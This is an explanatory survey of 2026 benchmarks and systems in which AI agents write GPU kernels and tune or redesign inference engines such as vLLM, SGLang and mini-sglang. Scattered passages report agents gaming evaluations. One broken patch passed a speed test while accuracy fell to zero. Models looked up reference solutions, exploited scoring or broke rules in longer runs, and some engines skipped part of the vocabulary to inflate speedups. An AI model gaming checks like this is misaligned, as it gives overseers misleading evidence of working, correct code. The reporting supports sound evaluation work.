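*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compares models' kernels with a faster PyTorch baseline and checks their answers more strictly. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices at full precision, which tensor cores cannot do. The benchmark's baseline turns on a setting called TF32, which rounds the inputs slightly so that PyTorch can use the tensor cores. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×. None of the seven models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged more than 1× at any level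 of difficulty.

Kernels with an average speedup below 1 can still be useful, since an engineer can keep PyTorch's version wherever it is faster. Memory use also matters. GPT-5.5's correct kernels saved memory on 82% of the single-operation problems but on only 36% of the complete architectures. Of all its correct kernels, 28% increased peak memory use.

Newer benchmarks also test more specific skills. *D2K-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can turn an expert's design into an efficient kernel, and *KernelGenBench* (2026) covers several hardware platforms. Shen and colleagues explain that FlashInfer-Bench runs the generated kernels inside a serving engine. This can reveal kernels that are fast on their own but do little to speed up a real server.

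Costa and colleagues show progress between models more clearly. They gave six OpenAI models the same 16-bit matrix multiplication to optimise and the same budget. Before the test, they tuned the Triton baseline for the GPU, because a weak baseline would have exaggerated the gains.

| Model | Speed relative to tuned Triton |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73× |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.87× |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.87× |
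| GPT-5.6 Luna | No accepted kernel |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.97× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.00× |

Matching Triton is a good result here because this is one of the operations that Triton already handles best. But on an H100, Astra's 16-bit multiplication reached only 0.83× the speed of Triton's.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an early example of an AI system improving kernels already used in production. An engineer gives it a program, marks the parts it may change and supplies a function that scores each version. Two Gemini models then suggest changes in an evolutionary search, with several earlier programs included in each prompt. The smaller model makes many quick suggestions, and the larger one makes fewer but better ones.

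Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini's training by 23% on average. AlphaEvolve did this by improving the rule that chooses the tile sizes, without changing the multiplication itself. Google's engineers collected matrix shapes from real use, let AlphaEvolve work with half of them and tested the new rule on the other half to check that it worked on shapes it hadn't been tuned for. Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of it.

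AlphaEvolve also worked on a Transformer model that Google runs on GPUs for inference. Starting from low-level code that a compiler had already optimised, it made the FlashAttention kernel 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. Google tested the new code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that it was correct.

The training result is close to self-optimisation under human direction, because Gemini models sped up the training of Gemini. Google's engineers chose the kernel and wrote the scoring function. The kernel is used in training rather than inference, so speeding it up did not make AlphaEvolve itself respond faster. All the figures come from Google.

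Ye and colleagues describe NVIDIA's AVO, short for "agentic variation operators", which keeps the evolutionary search but uses autonomous coding agents instead of fixed rules to change and combine programs. Unlike a single model call, a coding agent can test and repair a candidate program before submitting it. The blogger maderix writes in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?* that NVIDIA's agents beat the company's own hand-tuned libraries this way in March 2026.

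### What kernel agents achieved in 2026

The best-documented results of 2026 come from Costa and colleagues and from CAKE, a system that Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University. CAKE's agents used GPT-5.6 Sol. All results in the table are from a B200 GPU.

| Kernel | Model | Baseline | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention, prefill | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official FlashKDA kernel | 2.05× |
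| Kimi Delta Attention, decode | GPT-5.6 Sol | FlashInfer library | 1.14× |
| FlashAttention, 16-bit | GPT-6 Astra | Tuned Triton | 1.24× on average, 1.37× at best |
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | GPT-6 Astra | Tuned Triton | 1.02× on average, 1.03× at best |

Kimi Delta Attention is a newer form of attention that carries a running state through the text. The agents could time the official prefill kernel but could not read its code, so they had to design their own. The 2.05× speedup is an average over six input sizes. The new kernel matched the reference output exactly in tests and worked in SGLang when serving Kimi K3.

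The agents gained less on kernels that experts had already refined. Ye and colleagues compared CAKE's kernels with eleven expert versions, including some from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library and the latest FlashAttention. This time, the agents could read the expert code. Their kernels matched or beat the expert versions in ten cases and reached 96.5% of the expert version's speed in the other. The best ran about 1.27 times as fast as the expert version.

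Some operations leave hardly any room for improvement. Astra's versions of simple activation functions such as ReLU ran within about 1% of Triton's speed. These functions do so little arithmetic per number that their speed depends almost entirely on how fast the GPU can move data.

Astra's speedup on FlashAttention ranged from 1.08× to 1.37× over five runs, each with a budget of about $15. A single run is therefore likely to achieve less than the best figure. The speedups were measured against Triton, so Astra's kernel may also be slower than FlashAttention-4, which experts designed for this generation of GPU.

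Meta makes the most ambitious claim about production use. According to maderix, its KernelEvolve agent went into use in April 2026 and increased the inference throughput of Meta's advertising models by 60% on NVIDIA GPUs, and training throughput on its own MTIA chips by more than 25%. The agent also produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks in *KernelBench*. These figures are second-hand, and the production gains are hard to judge without knowing how well Meta had tuned the code before. Advertising models also may not have the same bottlenecks as language models.

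A faster kernel has to work for more than one input size before a library can include it. CAKE's agents first find fast kernels for individual sizes. They then group the sizes and write code that chooses a kernel for each request, with a fallback for anything unexpected. One resulting family of kernels for small matrix multiplications took 18–23% less time than FlashInfer's version across 35 sizes. In a server running GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, these kernels increased throughput by up to 7.6% on one GPU but made no measurable difference on four.

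### Whether agents still need a compiler

Most GPU kernel programmers write in a language such as Triton. A compiler then translates the code through several intermediate representations (IRs) into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. Along the way, compilers try to remove what General Compute (2026) describes as unnecessary launches, memory traffic and precision. Agents can now do much of this work themselves, so compiler developers are arguing about whether a compiler still helps.

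In *Retire the Abstractions* (2026), Stuart Sul and Chris Ré of Stanford expect agents to make many kernel languages unnecessary, including their own group's ThunderKittens. Their first megakernel needed an extra layer of code to keep the complexity manageable, and even then took a couple of months to debug. This year they built another one with agents, without that layer. They still had to supply the main ideas, and they say no agent can produce a megakernel from a single prompt.

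Sul and Ré see a disadvantage in replacing a shared framework with generated kernels. Ten teams using the same framework all test the same code, which makes it more reliable, whereas ten teams with their own kernels each have a separate set of bugs. Sul and Ré kept their reference implementations and error tolerances when they gave up the framework, and they think a layer should be removed only if its tests can still be used afterwards.

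Costa and colleagues went further and had Astra translate Triton to PTX in place of the compiler. Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, objects to this mainly because of the computation it requires. A conventional program can plan a chip's memory use in milliseconds, whereas a language model does billions of operations for every token it writes. He compares this to video encoding, where an agent calls an existing encoder instead of working out the video itself. He does expect models to write kernels and parts of compilers.

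The cost of writing a kernel matters less if the kernel runs billions of times. Astra's simple kernels generally cost less than $1.50 each to write, and its convolutions and matrix multiplications cost roughly $5 to $12. But each kernel was for one GPU and one set of dimensions. A company that needs kernels for hundreds of such combinations would have to pay for each one, or have the agent write more general kernels.

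Developers of TVM, an open-source compiler for machine learning, also think agents should work on top of a compiler. Apache TVM (2026) argued in June that a compiler can hide most details for established kernels and hardware, but that new ones need more direct control. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) describes how TVM's developers extended this argument to agents in November. Every attempt at a faster kernel uses tokens and time, but agents that share an IR and a set of tools can reject many bad candidates early and don't have to rebuild the tools for each project. TVM's developers have written checkers for memory access and synchronisation, and have defined their IR in the proof language Lean. They accept that a future version might only analyse and verify code, without compiling anything.

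CAKE directly tests this idea. Its agents write in an IR that makes hardware decisions explicit, and the compiler reports which part of the program breaks a rule before the GPU runs it. Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write the main step of k-means, a clustering method that some video models use to group tokens, either in CAKE's IR or directly in CUDA and PTX. After 80 million tokens, the median result with the IR was 1.144 times the speed of a tuned baseline, compared with 0.928 times for direct code. The runs with the IR also took about half as long.

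Each kind had only three runs, and their results overlapped. The best direct run reached 1.151×, above the median for the IR. The IR's designers ran the test themselves, and it covered only one kernel. A newer model might need less help, since Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at writing PTX directly.

Together AI came to a different conclusion with its Together Compiler, released in November. *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that the compiler produced up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X in the company's own benchmarks. Engineers approve every change before it goes into production. Agents working from the source code eventually achieved better performance than those using an intermediate representation (IR), because the IR could not express some of the optimisations they found. Together's developers had thought an IR would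 help agents understand complicated inference code, and agents working from the source did spend about 20% of their time reading it.

CAKE partly addresses that problem by letting the IR change. Agents can propose adding an operation they need that the IR lacks, and they can add a check for a mistake that makes many candidates fail. People still decide whether to merge these changes. Together's objection would then apply mainly to IRs that stay fixed, although extending an IR takes work that agents with access to the source code can avoid.

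Correctness is a stronger reason to keep parts of the compiler. Costa and colleagues tried requiring a proof from Volta, which checks whether two kernels do the same computation. Volta did not support many of the newer GPU instructions, so Astra had to avoid them. Its FlashAttention kernel fell from 1.37 times Triton's speed to 0.78 times, and its matrix multiplication from 1.03 to 0.24. The researchers then extended Volta from 42,000 to 60,000 lines of code, which let it verify most of the fast kernels, but each instruction they added could also introduce an error in Volta itself.

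Some developers keep the compiler but make it easier for automated search to work with. NVIDIA's CompileIQ searches through internal compiler settings to find a good combination for each kernel. NVIDIA says this improved some of Meta's kernels by up to 15%. OpenAI instead used Codex to help remove automatic optimisations from its Triton compiler. Triton used to replace a multiplication followed by an addition with one combined instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. OpenAI removed this rule and put the combined instruction directly into the kernels that needed it. Barber, who works at Meta, explains that an agent can then change a line without accidentally triggering a different optimisation elsewhere.

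It is also unclear how much guidance agents need. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* divides the work among agents that profile the code, diagnose the bottleneck and suggest changes, and it stores lessons from each round in a shared memory. Together, however, found that giving its agents a collection of background knowledge reduced their speedups by 25–31% for the same optimisation time. Strategies written by experts also did worse than simply telling the agents to make the forward pass as fast as possible. Barber points out that the methods that failed in Together's tests closely resemble the standard advice for coding agents from about six months earlier.

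## Patching and tuning existing inference engines

An inference engine has a lot of ordinary code around its kernels, and many settings to choose. Four benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents can improve engines already in use, mainly vLLM and SGLang. They differ in how much the agent has to work out for itself. In the easiest case the instructions describe what is slow, and in the hardest the agent gets little more than a model, a GPU and two hours.

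### When the instructions describe the bottleneck

*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 54 past changes that made the two engines faster, 39 from vLLM and 15 from SGLang. As in GSO, the agent starts from the code before the change. It also gets a description of the bottleneck (but not the solution), two hours and one H100. The researchers then run the benchmark the original developer used, and compare time to first token where the benchmark reports it and throughput otherwise. A patch is fast enough if its result is no more than 5% worse than the developer's.

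A patch can pass this test without fixing the problem in the description, so there is a second test. Gemini 3 Flash compares the agent's patch with the developer's and decides whether both change the same code, or at least the same part of the engine. A patch is a "true success" only if it passes both tests.

| Scaffold and model | vLLM, fast enough | vLLM, true success | SGLang, fast enough | SGLang, true success |
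|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5 | 33.3% | 20.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| TRAE, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3% | 28.2% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| TRAE, GPT-5 | 20.5% | 17.9% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

(TRAE is an open-source scaffold from ByteDance.)

Judging patches by speed alone overstated the success rate by up to 20 percentage points. The largest gap was for Claude Code on SGLang, where seven patches across 15 tasks were fast enough but three of those changed the wrong code. With so few tasks, each patch changes the rate by almost seven points. Across all 216 attempts, 100 patches were fast enough, and 15 of those changed the wrong code.

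At least one of the 15 was fast because it was broken. The task was to speed up the code for models such as Bamba-9B, which use an alternative to attention. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working in TRAE, replaced a flexible array dimension with a fixed number. The engine then ran about as fast as with the developer's patch, but the model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 32% to 0%.

Some of the other 14 may have been useful, since an operator would welcome a real speedup from an unexpected part of the engine. Nangia and colleagues also have not compared the judge's decisions with those of human reviewers. A failed accuracy test is therefore a better reason to reject a patch than the judge's decision. All 85 true successes kept the model's accuracy within the allowed range.

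Most failures came after the agent had found the right code. Agents worked on the right part of the engine in 183 of the 216 attempts, but fewer than half of those patches were fast enough. GPT-5 in TRAE found the right code for 34 of the 39 vLLM tasks and succeeded on seven. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly decided to replace a slow pattern-matching step with a plain text search, but its code didn't run because of basic mistakes, such as writing "none" where Python requires "None". Agents also had help finding the right code, since the instructions describe the bottleneck.

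The scaffold mattered about as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in TRAE on vLLM, but far worse on SGLang. In Claude Code it tended to write partial fixes or find its own approach, whereas in TRAE it more often used the developer's technique, which worked well on SGLang.

Some of these public fixes may also have been in the agents' training data. One successful patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains a new comment signed "woosuk", the first name of one of vLLM's creators. The model may have memorised the real patch or imitated the style of other comments in the code.

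The main experiments used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so the results don't show how well newer models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra would do. Three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7, produced no working optimisation. MiniMax-M2.1 wrote more than 2,400 times that it needed to use its tools, but never used one. The benchmark also leaves out changes to ten or more files, which excludes most redesigns of a scheduler or cache.

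### Features that have to work on a live server

An agent that maintains an engine also has to add features, such as support for a newly released model, without breaking anything. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris et al., 2026) turns recent changes to SGLang into 53 such tasks. The instructions describe the behaviour users need and leave the implementation to the agent. Half the reference solutions change more than 550 lines, and the largest changes 6,077. Only three tasks have a speed requirement, so the results mainly show whether agents can change an engine correctly.

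In a pilot with web access, all three models tested looked up the original solutions, so the researchers blocked the web in the main runs, except for a site that hosts model weights. Hidden tests checked whether each patch added the new behaviour without breaking existing features.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best, each solving an average of 75% of the tasks per attempt. Claude Opus 5 solved 70% of the tasks in all three attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68%. The weakest of the 11 models, Inkling S, averaged 35%. GPT-5.6 Luna reached 64% for about $0.95 per task, compared with $17.40 for Claude Opus 5. The researchers dropped 28 candidate tasks that agents solved too often and 13 that no agent had solved, so an agent's success rate on SGLang's everyday work could be higher or lower.

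For 19 of the tasks, the hidden tests include starting a real server with real weights and sending it requests. On these tasks, 45.9% of the patches passed everything. Without the live-server tests, 69.4% would have passed, so about a third of the patches that passed the other tests failed the live-server ones. On a task to add support for a Gemma 4 model, 16 of 33 patches passed all the other tests but failed to serve the model correctly.

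Removing any tests would produce part of this difference, since a patch with fewer tests to pass has fewer chances to fail. To estimate how much, the researchers compared removing 38 live-server tests with removing 38 other tests from the same tasks. On average, 16.1 more patches passed without the live-server tests, and 8.0 more passed without the other tests. The live-server tests seem to catch more faults, but the gap is only about two percentage points in the pass rate, and the uncertainty range includes zero.

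Agents had more trouble when parts of the engine interact. They passed 69.0% of the time on tasks whose tests involve one area, such as running the model or managing the cache, but only 47.7% on tasks whose tests involve several. Among tasks that need a GPU, the pass rate was 29 percentage points lower when the tests check how overlapping operations coordinate, though only six tasks have such tests. This weakness matters for using agents to redesign a scheduler, which has to coordinate many requests at once. Agents did best on kernels, quantisation and performance, at 74.6%, and worst on adding support for models and hardware backends, at 42.9%.

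The two best models did no better in their makers' own scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 fell from 75.5% to 69.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75.5% to 73.6% in Codex. Williams and colleagues also tested other recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Having to beat the reference solution

A patch for SGLang can pass all these tests without being as good as the one the developers wrote. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Φ-Bench*, set a much higher standard for speed. Their 85 tasks come from software for training and running language models, and have three formats:

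- In 55 kernel tasks, the agent writes or speeds up one function in a single file.
- In 20 long implementation tasks, it adds or improves a feature across several files.
- In 10 end-to-end optimisation tasks, it gets a workload and a goal, and may change anything in the repository.

Some tasks only require working code, and the agent gets full marks if every test passes and nothing otherwise. On performance tasks, the agent has to beat the reference solution. If the reference solution makes the program *s*<sub>ref</sub> times as fast and the agent's correct solution makes it *s* times as fast, the agent's score is

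$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le s_{\text{ref}}, \\ \min\left(1,\ \dfrac{\ln(s/s_{\text{ref}})}{\ln s_{\text{ref}}}\right) & \text{if } s > s_{\text{ref}}. \end{cases}$$

If the reference solution makes a program 1.5 times as fast, an agent that also reaches 1.5× scores zero, one that reaches 1.8× scores 0.45, and one that reaches 2.25× gets full marks. Full marks require the square of the reference speedup. This is easy to reach when the reference gain is small, since a reference speedup of 1.1× requires only 1.21×, but a reference speedup of 3× requires 9×.

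Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 36.53%. Equalling the experts on a performance task earns nothing, so the remaining 63.47% isn't a failure rate. GSO counts a task as solved at 95% of the expert's speedup, so the two benchmarks' percentages aren't comparable. On the inference and serving tasks, Kimi K3 scored highest with 30.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 26.2%.

| Model | All tasks | Kernel tasks | Long implementation | End-to-end optimisation |
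|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.53% | 37.16% | 21.60% | 62.94% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.12% | 26.09% | 19.55% | 56.41% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 27.73% | 28.79% | 16.61% | 44.10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.51% | 25.46% | 13.98% | 40.33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.31% | 16.05% | 11.45% | 1.97% |

All eight models did worse on long implementation tasks than on kernels. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 21.60% on the long tasks and 37.16% on kernels. But it scored 62.94% on the end-to-end tasks, where it could edit the whole repository, so agents don't necessarily get worse as the amount of code grows.

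The rules may explain some of that rise. An agent can submit only one solution to a kernel task but up to 16 to an end-to-end task, where it gets feedback after each and is scored on the best. There are also only ten end-to-end tasks, and they can be narrow. One is to speed up a single attention call in vLLM. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can optimise a complete engine.

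Ding and colleagues also looked at how three models worked on one of the end-to-end tasks, training the best possible model with a fixed amount of computation. Claude Opus 5 built a short local version of the test and used it to discard weak ideas before submitting anything. When one change seemed to slow the program down, it found that the edit had forced the compiler to start from scratch, so it repeated the comparison under equal conditions and kept the change. DeepSeek V4 Pro often changed several things at once, so it couldn't tell which had helped, and it wasted a submission on a trained model that wouldn't load.

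This was a single training task, although the same habits would help with inference code. GPT-5.6 Sol used Codex in this benchmark and the other models used Claude Code. The benchmark has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Two hours to set up a fast server

*InferenceBench* leaves most decisions to the agent. The agent gets the weights of Mistral-7B, one H100, internet access and two hours, and must leave a server running at the end. It can use any engine, change any setting or write its own code. It gets no starting code, but the instructions list engines and techniques it could try.

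Each run has one of four goals. In the prefill scenario, prompts of up to 8,192 tokens arrive one at a time, and the agent has to reduce the time to first token. In the decode scenario, answers are up to 8,192 tokens long, and the agent has to reduce the time per output token. In the throughput scenario, up to 64 requests arrive at once. The balanced scenario combines all three measures, with four requests at a time. The researchers tested each of 15 agent configurations three times per scenario, for a total of 180 runs.

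The server has to keep at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. If it fails that test, doesn't work at the end or breaks the rules, the run counts as 1×, the speed of a plain PyTorch server. This happened in 11 runs. The overall result is the geometric mean of the four speedups.

| Method | Prefill | Decode | Throughput | Balanced | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
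| Parameter search (SMAC) on vLLM | 4.37× | 15.23× | 46.70× | 5.69× | 11.53× |
| Random search on vLLM | 4.21× | 11.34× | 41.81× | 5.42× | 10.20× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47× | 12.03× | 33.93× | 3.01× | 8.08× |
| GLM-5 | 3.44× | 4.45× | 26.36× | 3.66× | 6.20× |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.06× | 2.59× | 19.11× | 2.08× | 4.22× |
| vLLM with default settings | 1.25× | 2.25× | 48.69× | 1.96× | 4.05× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.07× | 1.00× | 19.02× | 1.27× | 2.25× |

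Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best agent, with an overall speedup of 8.08×. Running vLLM with its default settings gives 4.05×, and only seven of the 15 agent configurations beat that.

A simple parameter search, run by a conventional program with no language model, did much better than any agent. The program picks values for vLLM's documented settings, such as the maximum batch size, the number format and how many tokens to propose in speculative decoding. It then starts the server, times it and tries other values until the two hours are up. One search method, SMAC, uses earlier results to choose which values to try next. Random search ignores earlier results and still reached 10.20×.

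No agent matched the throughput of vLLM's default settings on average, and neither did the SMAC optimiser when it was limited to vLLM. The larger gain came from changing the engine. Searches on TGI, Hugging Face's engine, reached up to 89× the throughput of the PyTorch server.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they started with an empty folder, while people had chosen the search program's engine and listed the settings it could change. To see how much this mattered, the researchers gave two agents a working vLLM server at the start. GPT-5.4 then finished all 12 of its runs with a valid server, up from 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 11, up from five. Their overall speedups rose to about 6.2× and 7.8×. Setting up the server therefore explains part of the gap, but both agents remained well behind the search program.

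### Many ideas and few experiments

The agents knew what could make a server faster. Quantisation comes up in 96% of the transcripts and speculative decoding in 84%. But in the median run, the agent tried only one set of non-default vLLM settings, and agents tried three or more in only 2% of runs. When agents restarted a server, they usually kept the same settings, probably to recover from a crash.

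In one run typical of the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 had a working server after 28 minutes and tried two small changes, one of which ran out of memory. For roughly the last 90 minutes, it repeatedly checked that the server was ready and restated its plan. Its stated reason was that further changes might break the server.

A few runs were much more careful. In one, GPT-5.4 tested three changes separately for the balanced scenario. It kept the two that helped and reversed the third, which slowed decoding.

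Agents also settled on an engine too early. They delivered vLLM in 169 of the 180 runs and never delivered TGI when they were free to choose. When the researchers required GPT-5.4 to use TGI, its average throughput rose from 25.84× to 61.38×. The choice of engine accounts for more than half of the gap between GPT-5.4 and the best search in that scenario. The agent could have discovered the difference by running and timing a second engine.

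The list of techniques in the instructions helped some agents. Without it, GPT-5.4's overall speedup fell from 5.08× to 2.62×. Claude Opus 4.7's speedup hardly changed, going from 2.25× to 2.54×, but far more of its runs broke the rules. GPT-5.4's original result therefore owed a good deal to people who had already narrowed down what was worth trying.

The agents' methods did not always work as well on other hardware and models. On an A100, GPT-5.4's prefill speedup fell from 3.53× to 1.22×, measured against a PyTorch server on the same GPU. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, only five of its 12 runs produced a valid server. An agent that relies on familiar methods may do worse when a company changes its GPUs or releases a model with a different design.

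### Fast servers that the agents lost

Some agents found a fast configuration but failed to keep it. The researchers measured this by rescoring each run using the fastest valid server the agent had measured at any point.

| Agent | Server delivered | Best server found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.08× | 9.44× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.16× | 8.12× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.89× | 7.77× |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.22× | 6.81× |
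| GLM-5 | 6.20× | 6.36× |

Claude Opus 4.6 found servers twice as fast as the ones it delivered. GLM-5 ranked second on delivered servers mainly because it kept its improvements. Even when scored on the fastest servers they found, all the agents stayed below the 11.53× that SMAC achieved.

Agents look better when we take the best one for each scenario. Their fastest servers reached 7.84× for prefill and 18.07× for decode, compared with 5.06× and 15.23× for the best searches. On throughput, agents reached only 37.21×, far below the 89× from TGI. These numbers combine the best results of different agents, so nobody could have obtained them by choosing one agent in advance. Still, agents sometimes found settings for a single user that the searches had missed.

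In one of the lost runs, Claude Opus 4.6 removed quantisation and changed the KV cache format in the same step. The server crashed, and the agent left it that way. Among the 63 runs that didn't count, the researchers saw none in which the agent clearly went back to an earlier, simpler version after a failed experiment. A program outside the agent could restore the earlier version automatically, as in HeyGen's loop for its video decoder.

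Better instructions also helped. The researchers told two agents to measure a baseline first, change one thing at a time, write down each result and save the last 15 minutes for checking the final server. They gave no new advice on engines or settings. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 2.25× to 8.61×, slightly more than the best agent achieved with the standard instructions. Its valid runs rose from five to 11 out of 12. Its poor original result seems to have had little to do with its knowledge of inference. GPT-5.4 already worked more carefully and improved much less, from 5.08× to 5.51×.

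More time did not always improve the results. Three older Claude models had between one and eight hours to work. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 2.42× with one hour to 3.37× with two, then slipped to 3.24× with eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the same pattern. In the longer runs, agents more often ended with a broken or invalid server, partly because they had more time to overwrite one that worked or to exploit the scoring.

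All of these runs took place in April 2026, and the newest agents tested were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It is unclear whether Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5 would still lose to a random search. Newer models show signs of experimenting more carefully. Claude Opus 5 checked a suspicious slowdown in *Φ-Bench*, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 compared 32 and 36 simultaneous sessions in ServerBench. Testing the newer models would be fairly cheap, since a full set of 12 runs cost between about $70 and $1,650 per agent, including the GPU.

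## Redesigning a complete inference engine

Most agents in *InferenceBench* ran vLLM with a single set of options. Other experiments from 2026 usually gave agents eight hours or more, and in one case over four days, to change how the whole engine works. Their best results were much better than those in *InferenceBench*, although the agents often had an easier target to beat.

### Forty hours on a small engine

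SEIS starts from mini-sglang, a compact engine that already has a paged KV cache, a fast attention library and CUDA graphs. In each two-hour session, the agent gets its own copy of the code, some test workloads and a scoring script that it may not change. The goal is to answer one request at a time as fast as possible. The instructions don't suggest any techniques.

When a session ends, a program outside the agent checks whether the new engine's predictions are still close to the original's. If they are, the next session in the chain starts from the new code and can read the earlier sessions' reports. Otherwise, it starts from the last engine that passed. An engine can pass even if it has become slower, so an agent can leave a half-finished redesign for the next session to complete. A strict keep-or-revert loop, which undoes any change that doesn't make the engine faster, would have discarded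 that work.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each worked on 12 chains of 20 sessions. Three of each agent's chains ran in isolation. Six ran in groups of three, where the agent read the code and reports from the other chains in the group, either every three sessions or every nine. The last three had a smaller context window, so the agent had to keep summarising its own history.

To test whether inheriting work helped, Xu and colleagues compared the chains against first sessions, which all started independently from the original engine. The table leaves out the chains with the smaller context window and gives speedups on the workloads the agents used during development.

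| Agent | Best of nine first sessions | Slowest final engine of nine chains | Fastest final engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.99× | 2.88× | 6.28× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.46× | 1.84× | 2.96× |

A 20-session chain uses more resources than nine separate sessions, so the table alone doesn't settle whether chaining works better. But after two sessions, the typical chain had already beaten the expected best of two independent sessions. Independent sessions tend to repeat the same first steps. In the chain that produced the best engine, early sessions rewrote the matrix multiplications and fused small operations, so later ones could concentrate on delays caused by the CPU.

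The gap between the two agents is harder to interpret. Claude's median session lasted 113 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's only 63, so GPT-5.6 Sol left much of its time unused. Several of its engines also skipped part of the output vocabulary, which inflates their speedups.

### From 594 to 1,942 tokens per second

The best engine came from one of Claude's chains. On 100 maths questions, with answers of natural length, it produced 1,942 tokens per second, compared with 594 for the original. The average wait for a complete answer fell from 295 to 89 milliseconds. The model answered 58.5% of a larger set of maths questions correctly, compared with 57.4% before.

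The agents changed 30 files. In a test with 128 output tokens, kernel calls per token fell from 403 to 134. The original engine used 169 of its calls for normalisation and other small operations on individual numbers. The new engine fuses nearly all of these into other kernels. It also stores the weights of its matrix multiplications as 8-bit integers, which halves the bytes the GPU reads for them.

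Xu and colleagues also compared the engine with vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. They first tuned all three through their public settings, trying different number formats and forms of speculative decoding. The agents' engine was still 2.81 to 3.10 times as fast as the tuned engines. That puts those three at roughly 630 to 690 tokens per second, barely faster than mini-sglang was before the agents began.

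This result is weak evidence of how the engines would compare in a data centre. Production engines have schedulers and memory managers designed to serve many people at once, which are of little use with one request at a time. Xu and colleagues did not test the new engine with several simultaneous requests. Cutting kernel launches also helps a model this small more than it would help a large one. The agents achieved a similar speedup, 3.13×, on Llama-3.2-1B, but that model is also very small. The work did not make Claude itself run faster.

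### Checking several tokens in one pass

Most of the speedup came from making ordinary decoding faster. The best engine still ran at 3.08 times the original speed with speculative decoding turned off. Speculative decoding took the agents longest to get working, and its development showed how one optimisation can depend on others.

The best SEIS engine predicts the next few tokens without a draft model. It searches the prompt and the answer so far for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens, and proposes the tokens that followed them there. The main model then processes all the proposed tokens in one forward pass, which gives its own prediction at each position. The engine keeps the proposed tokens up to the first mismatch. It also adds one token from the main model, which is either a correction or, if every proposed token matched, the next token.

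Suppose the engine proposes *k* tokens and the main model accepts each with probability *a*, independently of the others. The engine can only use the second proposed token if the first was also right, which happens with probability *a*², and so on. Counting the extra token from the main model, the expected number of tokens per pass is

$$E = 1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}.$$

With *a* = 0.6 and *k* = 4, this gives about 2.3 tokens.

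| Acceptance probability | 4 proposed tokens | 8 proposed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 2.47 |
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 4.33 |

Guessing more tokens at a time helps only if the guesses are accurate. At *a* = 0.6, even an unlimited number of proposed tokens would produce just 2.5 tokens per pass. Real text also violates the independence assumption. When an answer copies a passage from the prompt, the engine may guess a long run of tokens correctly, but in new text it may guess almost none. The SEIS engine therefore tracks how accurate its guesses have been and chooses each time between ordinary decoding and checking eight or sixteen positions.

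Whether this saves time also depends on how long the checking pass takes. If it takes *c* times as long as an ordinary pass, and the guesses take almost no time to produce, decoding speeds up by a factor of *E*/*c*. In session 10, an agent in one chain measured 1.9 tokens per checking pass, but each checking pass took as long as 2.2 ordinary ones. Speculative decoding would have slowed decoding to about 86% of its original speed, so the agent was right to reject it.

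In theory, a checking pass takes only a little longer than an ordinary one, because the GPU reads each weight once and uses it for every position. This requires kernels that can process several positions efficiently. The best engine has matrix multiplication kernels for this purpose, and an attention kernel that reads the KV cache once for all the positions. It also has to reserve cache space for the proposed tokens and keep only the entries for those it accepts. None of these changes is much use without the others, so the agents couldn't build speculative decoding through a series of small improvements.

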